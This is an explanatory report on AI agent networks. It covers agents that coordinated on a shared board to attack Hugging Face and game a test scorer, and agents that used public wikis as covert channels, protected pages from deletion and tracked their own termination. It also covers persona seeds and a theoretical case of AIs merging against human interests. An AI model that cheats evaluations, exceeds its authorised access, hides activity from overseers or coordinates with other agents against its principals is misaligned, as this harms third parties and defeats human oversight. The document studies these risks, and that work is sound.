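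The 90% figure comes from agents that had already spent hours on a board devoted to cheating, and most had got there because they were looking for a way to cheat. It therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten AI agents would join an attack if invited. The figure is strong evidence of how quickly a group that is already cooperating can change direction, but much weaker evidence of how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same messages.

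About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran here with reduced safeguards. Neither report gives how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, so this split doesn't show which model was more likely to join.

### How an agent joined

An agent usually came to the board after getting stuck and looking for a way to cheat. It explored the store, noticed other agents' activity and then found folders whose names were messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Newcomers generally understood the terse messages at once. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks.

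OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when they could spend more reasoning effort. Their willingness also seems to come partly from training. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. Its researchers found in training records that models had, in rare cases, improvised their own channels even with the tool switched off, and that training had rewarded them for it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

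On the first evening, the messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Agents with identical tasks formed teams. As the board grew, agents increasingly told each other what to do. The successor to PHASEONE10841 sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

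The agents also developed rules that let any of them claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file from its own copy after nobody vetoed the plan in that time. The owner later came back and thanked it. At other times agents followed the rules only in form. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

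By 13 July, impersonation had become a problem because anyone could post under any name. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check the sender. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages that day. METR found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The clearest sign of the network's influence is that some agents risked their own tasks for it. Some experiments required an agent to submit its answer early, or to crash its own target program with no way to restore it. On the successor's instructions, some agents became "recruiters" that looked for others with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. When one volunteer tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, another agent told the volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer appears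 to have gone ahead.

That argument relied on the mistake about the scorer. Agents that had seen a flag by the wrong route called themselves "poisoned" and assumed they would fail whatever they did. One of them, with a very large budget left, decided to end its run for the team because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". It could probably have submitted the flag and passed. So the sacrifices were real, but the agents making them thought they had little to lose. Agents that thought they had more to lose were more careful. One had invented a type of experiment that put its own score at risk, but it removed its version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk too great.

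### Why they joined, and which ones held back

To find out why agents attacked Hugging Face, METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
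| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents were acting on an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. Nearly all of them thought the attack would help them pass the test, which suggests that most weren't obeying anyone when they joined. But these figures probably understate the board's influence, because the agents got the credentials and the method of attack from it, along with the belief that there was a scorer to defeat. An agent could follow its own aim and still depend entirely on the other agents for its idea of how to achieve it. Many had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and hoped to find something useful to share.

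The agents generally knew that they were doing something they shouldn't. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended, and found no agent that decided attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". The agents in Wu and colleagues' experiments were similarly ready to continue harmful work already under way.

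Some agents held back. One recognised the uploaded datasets as malicious and refused to take part in the attack. METR describes no other complete refusal, but it gives this one only as an example, so there may have been others. Up to about 50 of the board's 533 long-standing users didn't join, and METR doesn't say how many of them refused on principle. Another agent chose not to use a credential that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using its stolen logins.

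A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. According to one of METR's AI analysts, some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report a problem and didn't look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell.

### How OpenAI explains it

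OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents that led them to "deviate from their goal". It supports the first two with the 93% figure and the link between reasoning effort and use of the board. It also acknowledges that training rewarded some of the behaviour. In several tasks, models got credit for probing and exploiting systems they weren't supposed to touch, and this became more common as training went on.

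The two reports describe the agents' purpose differently. OpenAI presents the attack as models trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR says that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that their main reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The table gives some support to both, since 89 of the 100 agents were also interested in solutions or in records of other attempts. When METR's analysts tried to identify each agent's main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

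The agents already had the stolen answers and went on to organise a multi-day research effort on how to hide the cheating, which grew as more of them joined. This makes the network more worrying than if the agents had only shared answers, as a group of students might. The effort was still aimed at an automated grader, though. The investigators found very little reasoning about hiding things from people, and most of it concerned outsiders such as Hugging Face's staff.

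When OpenAI gave models the system prompt and software that its public coding product uses, their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on the test conditions. They didn't measure willingness to follow other agents, and they don't show that attacks would stay rare in a large group of agents that had already found each other, as in the case where nearly all the agents joined.

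### How far to trust the findings

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the research model themselves because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. METR took no payment, and says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise.

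The volume of material caused a more serious problem. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that these analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR has no specific evidence that the analysts lied, but couldn't rule it out.

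These problems affect some findings more than others. The general scale of the incident is solid, because the message count comes from a copy of the board itself, and a random check of 100 messages traced 99 to agents whose transcripts the investigators had. The figure of 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier, though the messages also show the rush of activity on 11 July. The table of motives is the weakest part, because an AI did the tagging and nobody checked it in detail. The reason an agent wrote down also may not be the real cause of what it did.

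Neither report includes a controlled comparison. Separating the effect of the board from that of the impossible tasks would require running similar agents on the same tasks without a board, and on solvable tasks with one. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison by rebuilding reported incidents offline, with and without the reported cause. Across 108 replications, current models repeated the reported mistake in 18–33% of runs when the cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Restating a rule against the mistake left most of the harm in place. That fits what happened in July, when agents noted the limits of their task and carried on.

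### Was it absorption?

Absorption is a fair description of what happened, because these agents joined an outside network and worked on its projects. The other agents were outsiders to each one because they were not its developer, operator or user, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses the incident as a worked example and begins with the observation that the agents collectively did something nobody had asked any of them to do.

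This is arguably a weak case, though, because almost all the attackers were copies of one model, and the few GPT-5.6 Sol agents came from the same company. Copies with the same training, stuck in the same way, are likely to favour the same way out, so it took little to bring them together. Agents from different developers might have ignored each other or argued. METR mentions that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, but the July incident provides almost no evidence about how well a mixed group would cooperate.

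Most agents also kept their original aim of passing the test, and many used the board as a means to that end. The board was only a list of folder names that agents wrote and read, with no goals of its own. The successor to PHASEONE10841 came closest to being a ringleader, but it had little control over the others. Its share of the assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and continued it after the successor seemed to lose interest, having found no link to the target programs. It would therefore be wrong to say that one agent had captured the rest.

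The agents also readily accepted direction from one another. Their instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, but an agent that obtained some cloud credentials reasoned that it could try them because nobody on the board had said to hold off. Another agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the plan after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering. The veto prevented some harm, but the agent had still asked the wrong party for permission.

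The agents may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the models had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings. This would make the incident similar to prompt injection, except that the senders had no plan to hijack anyone and the agents receiving the messages mostly shared their goals.

On balance, this seems to be a shallow form of absorption. The network changed what the agents worked on from hour to hour and persuaded a few to give up their own chance of passing, but it rarely gave them a new aim. In a deeper case, agents would drop solvable tasks or different goals to serve the group.

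People disagree about whether the incident was an early sign of something catastrophic or mainly a security failure. OpenAI could still stop its agents, so it wasn't a loss of control in the narrow sense. On 19 July its staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs less than six hours after the alert. But by then the main board had existed for nearly eleven days, and the people who could have ended it sooner hadn't understood what the agents were using it for.

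## Can a network of AI agents outlast the agents that started it?

Networks of AI agents have outlasted their individual members, but nobody has yet shown one that kept going after people stopped supplying it with new agents. In May and June 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents left messages for one another on an old German wiki, and agents that started weeks later were still using it. This matters for capture because shutting down an agent is the simplest way to end an outsider's control of it, but a shutdown achieves little if the next agent comes under the same influence.

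The influence can stay in a place, such as a web page that new agents read, or in a text that agents or people keep copying into new conversations. Training can also turn it into a habit, so that newly started agents look for each other without having read anything. Deleting the page doesn't remove copied texts or trained habits. A text has to be stopped wherever people or agents copy it, and a habit ends only when developers retrain or replace the model.

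### A message board on a German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old site for German-speaking programmers. Anyone could edit it, but people had done so only about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by AI agents under more than 3,700 names. Most of the posts were on DseWiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki itself.

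The agents were doing timed research on the web, each with a series of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then waited about 43 minutes without knowing what would come next. From the second question on, it had very little time for each answer, about 65 seconds in some cases. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the web but not write to it.

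Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so an answer on the wiki was still useful after the agent that posted it had finished. The agents asked each other for answers and pooled results. They especially sought later questions in advance, because that gave them more time. Some tried to predict the questions by working out the random number generator behind them. Others compressed part of a large dataset on American colleges and stored it across several pages.

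The count averages about five posts per name. Names are a poor guide to the number of agents, because one agent could use several, but the pattern suggests that most agents wrote a little and left, while the pages linked them to later agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit another public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents first write to DseWiki, posting lists of useful links |
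| 2 June | A moderator notices the pages and cleans them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent sees that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order and makes a backup |
| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits abruptly stop |
| 1–2 July | Agents make one last burst of edits, on a different topic |
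| 4 September | Von Arx and colleagues publish their findings |

The backup page's name began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach it last. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that one agent also posted a notice telling others which backup to try if the original vanished. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the moderator was deleting around 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links, and the moderator restored it nine times.

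None of this required a plan to keep the network alive, since an agent that needs an answer in the next hour has good reason to protect the page it is on. But some agents did think about shutdown. Von Arx and colleagues found that they set up "heartbeats", regular signals whose absence would show when an agent had stopped running, to discover when they would be terminated. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* mentions messages about keeping communication going after agents had been shut down. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, and OpenAI holds the agents' written reasoning, so it isn't clear whether any agent cared about the network beyond its own task.

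The activity stopped a day after the first visits from OpenAI's addresses. The moderator didn't end it, and Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. The board had stayed active despite the deletion of its pages and the constant replacement of its members, but it went quiet when new agents stopped arriving. Since early September, editing DseWiki has required a password, according to *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*.

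### What OpenAI said about it

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, and 98.5% of the agents' edits to DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. ChatGPT's web-reading tool usually fetched the edited page within minutes of an edit. Von Arx and colleagues don't know whether the task was part of training or a test.

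OpenAI at first said it couldn't respond to the findings because it hadn't seen the report before publication. A day later it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". Its statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'* (2026), said its agents had written to "several internet sites" and that the field lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) adds that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Some of its staff had probably seen the pages much earlier, since 33 addresses linked to OpenAI employees visited the wiki on 26 June alone.

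*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Von Arx, who doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Public attention might have forced OpenAI to be more careful. But OpenAI's responders, who were closest to the problem, had already underrated a warning. A security alert flagged unusual network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and they traced it to tests and let the run continue.

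### How new agents found the site

A board can outlast its members only if newcomers find it, and how they found this one is the biggest open question about the incident. The agents' common knowledge is probably part of the answer. Willison infers that they knew older wiki software would let them post and looked for sites that ran it, which would leave them far fewer places to try.

Agents built on the same model are also likely to narrow their choice of site in the same way. The researchers used this tendency to look for boards. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, what kinds of site might suit such agents, and it listed forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, it put UseModWiki, the software that DseWiki appears to use, second under wikis. Mowshowitz reports that researchers also found boards by asking OpenAI's Sol model where it would look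 if it went rogue. In game theory, a focal point, or Schelling point, is a choice that people converge on without communicating. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* interprets the wiki incident as convergence on a focal point, not a sign of consciousness.

A focal point explains why agents would try old wikis better than it explains why most of the posts ended up on a single wiki. Perhaps an early page was easy to find through a web search, or agents followed links from other sites, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

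Willison suggests another possibility, that training taught the models where to look. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If agents that consulted DseWiki scored better, later versions of the model might have knowledge of the wiki in their weights and go there from the start, without any agent having told them about it.

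This suggestion fits some of what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several new research models in May and June, the same weeks as the wiki activity, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. But that finding concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and if the research task was only a test, the agents' scores would not have changed the model.

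Mowshowitz also notes that the agents' ZZZ pages seem to explain the origin of a "zz" prefix that had puzzled people who studied the later incident. If so, something may have carried over from one group of agents to the other, although Von Arx and colleagues think the groups were distinct and OpenAI says the incidents weren't connected. This is weak evidence of a connection, because choosing a name that comes last in a list is an obvious trick that two groups of similar models could easily have thought of separately.

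OpenAI could test the training explanation by giving an early and a late version of the model the same research task, with DseWiki offline, and seeing whether the later version tries to reach the site more often. It could also read the reasoning of agents on their first visit. When Reuters asked in September, the company had not publicly explained how or why its agents came to use the sites.

### More sites, and other companies

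The search soon spread beyond DseWiki. For *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Reuters reviewed the work of six sets of investigators, all of whom found more than 10 new sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The investigators matched usernames or strings of text that appeared on several sites at about the same time, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. The sites included a high-school chemistry wiki, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link-shortening services at two universities. Reuters couldn't verify every claim.

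Most of these sites were much smaller than DseWiki. Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports close to 30 agent edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July, and more than 100 messages on a group of text-sharing sites. The agents had evidently tried many sites, so removing any one would have left them others. OpenAI told Reuters that its wider review had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale.

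Agents that can write in a shared place don't necessarily form a network. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI "rogue" agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports that agents, probably from OpenAI, took notes about their tasks on a public notepad. The Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found no sign that other agents used the notes to coordinate. Almost all the wiki edits it traced to these agents were tests in areas set aside for practice. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Foundation's services in May.

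Agents from other developers may be doing similar things, but there is little public evidence beyond METR's passing mention of other companies' message boards. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that volunteers who call themselves Swarmchasers have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, though most finds are a handful of posts and most of the new sites haven't been traced to any company. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a group of agents working on maths problems that began cheating and then countering one another's cheating, but Google DeepMind had set up that group itself.

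The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI as having reported misalignment incidents, a category that covers much more than message boards. The companies may also miss cases in their own records. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic used an AI to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had reached the internet, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

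### What agents did on a network built for them

Moltbook gives a rough idea of what happens when agents have a permanent meeting place and no shared problem to solve. Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched it in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and people watch. Within days, its agents appeared to be founding a religion and complaining about humans. The site soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned them, roughly 88 agents each, and that a person could post while pretending to be an agent.

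*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents on the site ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posted on a steady rhythm and an owner who stepped in disturbed it. The study measured how irregular each account's posting was with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores about 1.1, though its average gap is also four hours.

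None of the six viral episodes the study traced began with an account that was clearly acting on its own. Three began with accounts whose posting times suggested human involvement, one with an account whose timing was mixed, and two with accounts that had too few posts to classify. This method can misclassify accounts, because an agent that reacts to events may post irregularly and a person can post on a schedule. But the study found the same pattern in the accounts' content and ownership.

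The site also went offline for 44 hours and reset the agents' login keys. The study had classed about 88% of the accounts that returned early as human-influenced, so people seem to have done much of the work of restarting the network.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that the agents mostly didn't change one another. They kept their own writing habits and adapted very little to the agents they interacted with, and no account gained lasting influence. The study attributes this to the agents' lack of shared memory. Moltbook stored every post, but stored posts can't keep a group together if its members rarely use them.

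A DseWiki page could hold the exact answer an agent needed within the next minute, whereas Moltbook's agents had little to gain from one another. That probably explains more of the difference than the design of either site. The Moltbook findings also come from early 2026, and the models have improved a great deal since. Even so, attackers have used Moltbook as a channel, hiding instructions in hundreds of posts.

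### Personas that people carry from chat to chat

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes a kind of persistence that depends on people. From about spring 2025, some heavy users of chatbots, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, came to believe that their chatbot had awakened as a particular character. These characters had much in common, including a fascination with spirals and recursion. Their users started forums, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. They also posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona when someone else pastes them into a chatbot.

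Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seemed to lead people to do things that helped the persona and often harmed the person. In biological terms, the seed is roughly the genes, and the user and chatbot together are the host. Posting the seed passes it on, and rewording it introduces mutations. Seeds that people like to copy become more common, so after many rounds the surviving seeds should be good at getting copied, even if nobody designed them to be.

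Raymond Douglas, in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), asks what the comparison between AI personas and parasites would predict if it were right. Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads, since a parasite that needs a mobile host spreads less if it disables the host too soon. A persona that spreads through its user's public posts should therefore tend to leave the user well enough to keep posting, while a persona that stays with one user doesn't need that user to recruit others. Testing these predictions would require following many users over time, including those who never post.

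The comparison with infection is imperfect because similar personas can appear without any copying. A seed is only a few hundred words long, and nearly all of what it brings out is already in the model. In tests that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two copies of the model left to talk freely repeatedly drifted towards spiritual themes, sometimes exchanging spiral emojis, though nobody had given them a seed. If a thousand users report similar personas, some may have picked them up from a post while others simply asked the same model similar questions. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to trace distinctive wording from one conversation to the next, much as epidemiologists compare the genomes of viruses.

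A user and a chatbot can improve a seed text on purpose, whereas mutations in living things occur regardless of whether they are useful, so the text could adapt faster than a parasite would. But a company can change every copy of the host model at once. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Most of the protesters probably just liked the model, but their success showed that people's attachment to a system can keep it running after its developer has decided to end it.

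Perhaps the most important difference is that people did the copying Lopez described, and they can stop or have their posts deleted by a forum. The nearest evidence for spread without people comes from the *Mind Viruses* experiments, where a planted ideology spread between agents running on some models but not on others.

### Which ways of lasting have been shown

The evidence that part of a network can outlast the agents that started it is strongest for a place, such as a shared website. Some of DseWiki's pages served agents that started long after the agents that wrote them had probably finished, and agents had begun to defend the pages against deletion. A place is also the easiest part to deal with, as the password on DseWiki shows, if the site's owner notices and the agents can't easily move elsewhere. Agents often could move, though. In April 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to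 work together on a workbook using only local files struggled to share them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

Some texts have persisted because people copied them, and laboratory worms have spread without human help. There is now evidence of a milder kind of persistence in ordinary training and research. A model can only work from a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries that included instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.

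The part of the agent that resumed work thus inherited instructions that no person had written. This copying happened within one job, which is very different from text moving between strangers' systems. It would be more worrying if such summaries went into a memory shared with other agents. Text copied only by AI agents tends to lose detail, as the worm experiments showed, so a long chain of copies probably needs a stable original to return to, which a fixed place can provide.

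Training sometimes rewarded agents for making unauthorised channels, which encouraged a general habit, but nobody has shown that it taught them a particular address. In July, new agents were exchanging messages in OpenAI's software store within about a day of the hacking tests resuming, although the rebuild had erased the old message board. They may have learned to look for a board, or they may have faced the same problem as the earlier agents and had the same idea. Nobody has run the comparison that would distinguish these explanations.

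A habit learned in training would be the hardest to remove, because every new copy of the model would have it, even after the messages were deleted and the agents stopped. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Quarantine works as long as no other copy is in use and no later model learned from the quarantined model's output, but it would be far harder with a model whose weights were public.

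## Would advanced AI systems with different aims choose to merge?

Two advanced AI systems with different aims would have a good reason to merge if a fight would harm them both and neither could rely on the other's promises. Nobody has seen such a merger, and no current system could merge in the sense Dai described. The agents on OpenAI's message board offer little evidence either way, because most were copies of one model and had the same goal. The case for expecting mergers comes from bargaining theory and depends heavily on how well future AIs could check one another's designs.

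### What both sides save by not fighting

Suppose two AIs want the same 100 units of resources. If they fought, the stronger AI would have a 60% chance of winning and the weaker a 40% chance. The fight would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. On average, the stronger AI would get 0.6 × 80 = 48 units from fighting, and the weaker 0.4 × 80 = 32.

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80, and the stronger AI would have a 60% chance of winning. On average, fighting would get the stronger AI 48 units and the weaker one 32. A peaceful split destroys nothing, so both AIs prefer it to a fight if the stronger one gets between 48 and 68 units. That range is 20 units wide, the amount the fight would destroy. It is wider if the AIs dislike risk. For example, if an AI values x units at √x, a 60% chance of 80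 units is worth only as much to it as a certain 28.8 units, and a 40% chance is worth only as much as 12.8.

The AIs still have to pick one split from the range, and a joint objective can do that for them. Let x be the stronger AI's share, and let each AI's utility be the logarithm of what it gets, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. With weights equal to the chances of winning, a joint successor would maximise

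0.6·log x + 0.4·log(100 − x).

At the maximum, moving one more unit to the stronger AI adds as much on one side as it takes away on the other, so 0.6/x = 0.4/(100 − x) and x = 60. The stronger AI gets 12 units more than it could expect from a fight, and the weaker AI gets 8 more.

With these utilities, a weight of w always gives the stronger AI 100w units, so the weight alone determines the split. Any weight from 0.48 to 0.68 would also have been better for both AIs than fighting. Using the odds of winning as the weight is a natural choice, but the stronger AI could hold out for 0.65, so the formula only moves the bargaining from the split to the weight. The logarithm is also more convenient than realistic. An AI that really had this utility would accept a tiny share to avoid any risk of ending up with nothing.

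The result changes if each AI values every unit equally. The weighted average is then 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), which rises until x reaches 100, so the successor would give the stronger AI everything and the weaker AI would rather fight. The two could instead agree on a lottery in which the successor has a 60% chance of serving only the stronger AI's aims and a 40% chance of serving only the weaker AI's. The lottery is worth an average of 60 units to the stronger AI and 40 to the weaker one, and it again avoids the destruction a fight would cause.

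### Where the idea comes from

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* defines a values handshake as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person. It takes its example from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war could wipe out either AI, would use up resources, and might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. Alexander puts their odds of winning at 60–40. Instead of fighting, they replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix and can use each material for whichever product it suits best.

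Alexander published the essay on 1 April 2018, and Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* interprets the date as a way of keeping deniability. The essay later discusses trade between possible worlds, a much stranger idea that the argument about merging doesn't depend on.

Dai had made the economic case ten years earlier. Two companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and cope with not knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs but creates the lasting problem of getting managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai suggests that AIs could avoid that problem because they would only need to check once, while building the new AI, that it would pursue the agreed objective. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

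If each AI instead rewrites itself, someone has to verify that all of them have done so. Dai suggests a trusted third party, and points out that merging might therefore stop when only two groups are left, because no third party would remain to check them.

A merger has to combine the two AIs' beliefs as well as their aims. Dai's recipe averages each separately. But Andrew Critch showed in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when the two sides disagree about the facts, the best deal for both shifts weight over time towards the side whose predictions come true. Suppose the stronger AI, with weight 0.6, thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the weaker AI, with weight 0.4, thinks it has a 30% chance. If the event happens, the weights become proportional to 0.6 × 0.9 and 0.4 × 0.3, or about 82% and 18%. If it doesn't, they become about 18% and 82%. Both AIs would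 agree to this in advance because each expects to be right. The successor could therefore end up serving almost entirely one AI's aims, even if neither cheated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people can't take part in deals between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If there were 20 superintelligences that wanted different things, he says, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They wouldn't need to merge to do this, only to predict one another better than people can predict them.

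*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a merger in detail. In its "race" ending, America's leading AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, pursue different aims, neither of which their developers intended, but agree to support each other's interests against people. In 2029, after an arms build-up that both AIs encouraged, they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both, leaving it without a rival. Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the two AIs' aims, though the two governments believe it will look after both countries.

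People approve this merger and carry it out, which is perhaps the most useful detail in the story. The American government replaces its chips under international monitoring. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were replaced, but not what Consensus-1's aims were.

### Why a promise might not be enough

The political scientist James Fearon used similar arithmetic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why states go to war when a deal would spare both sides the losses of fighting. His answers apply quite well to AIs.

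States may disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. In the example, if each AI puts its own chance of winning at 60%, each expects 48 units from a fight, and an even split satisfies both. If each puts its chance at 70%, each expects 56, and no division of 100 units satisfies both. AIs that could show each other solid evidence of their strength would avoid this disagreement. But the evidence might also show a rival where to attack, so they might prefer to hide it.

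A second problem is that even when both sides know the odds, they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Suppose the stronger AI's chance of winning is 60% today but will fall to 20% in a year because its rival is growing faster. If they agree on a 60–40 split today, the rival can reopen the deal in a year, when it will expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 units from a fight and accept no less. That would leave the AI that was stronger with at most 36 units. It expects 48 from fighting today, so it attacks, even though both would have preferred a 60–40 split that lasted.

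When two AIs grow at different rates, the faster one could later use its greater power to reopen any agreement. Merging into a joint successor removes this risk because no separate rival remains. Unequal growth makes merging more attractive than relying on a promise, at least to the AI that is falling behind. The faster-growing AI would rather wait, but merging is also better for it if its rival would otherwise attack now.

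Two AIs that agree to merge into a shared successor could still betray each other during the handover. The appendix to *AI 2027* suggests replacing both sides' systems with the successor in stages, under mutual inspection. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that now run the successor as well as the whole of the other side. If the two sides began with equal strength, 1 unit each, the defector has 0.7 units against 1.3. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a defector's chance falls from 50% at the start to 35% at this stage, and to 10% once the replacement is 80% complete. Hidden data centres also become less useful, because more and more of each side's own machines would be searching for them.

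Merging by building a shared successor removes the need for goodwill between the two systems, but both must then rely entirely on the successor's design. If one side could hide a flaw in that design, it would gain control of both sides' machines without a fight.

### Checking what the other AI wants

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AIs could do this checking. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) objects that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility functions, in which case merging their values would be hardly more feasible than merging people's. It compares AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Researchers can interpret only a small part of what the weights of today's models do.

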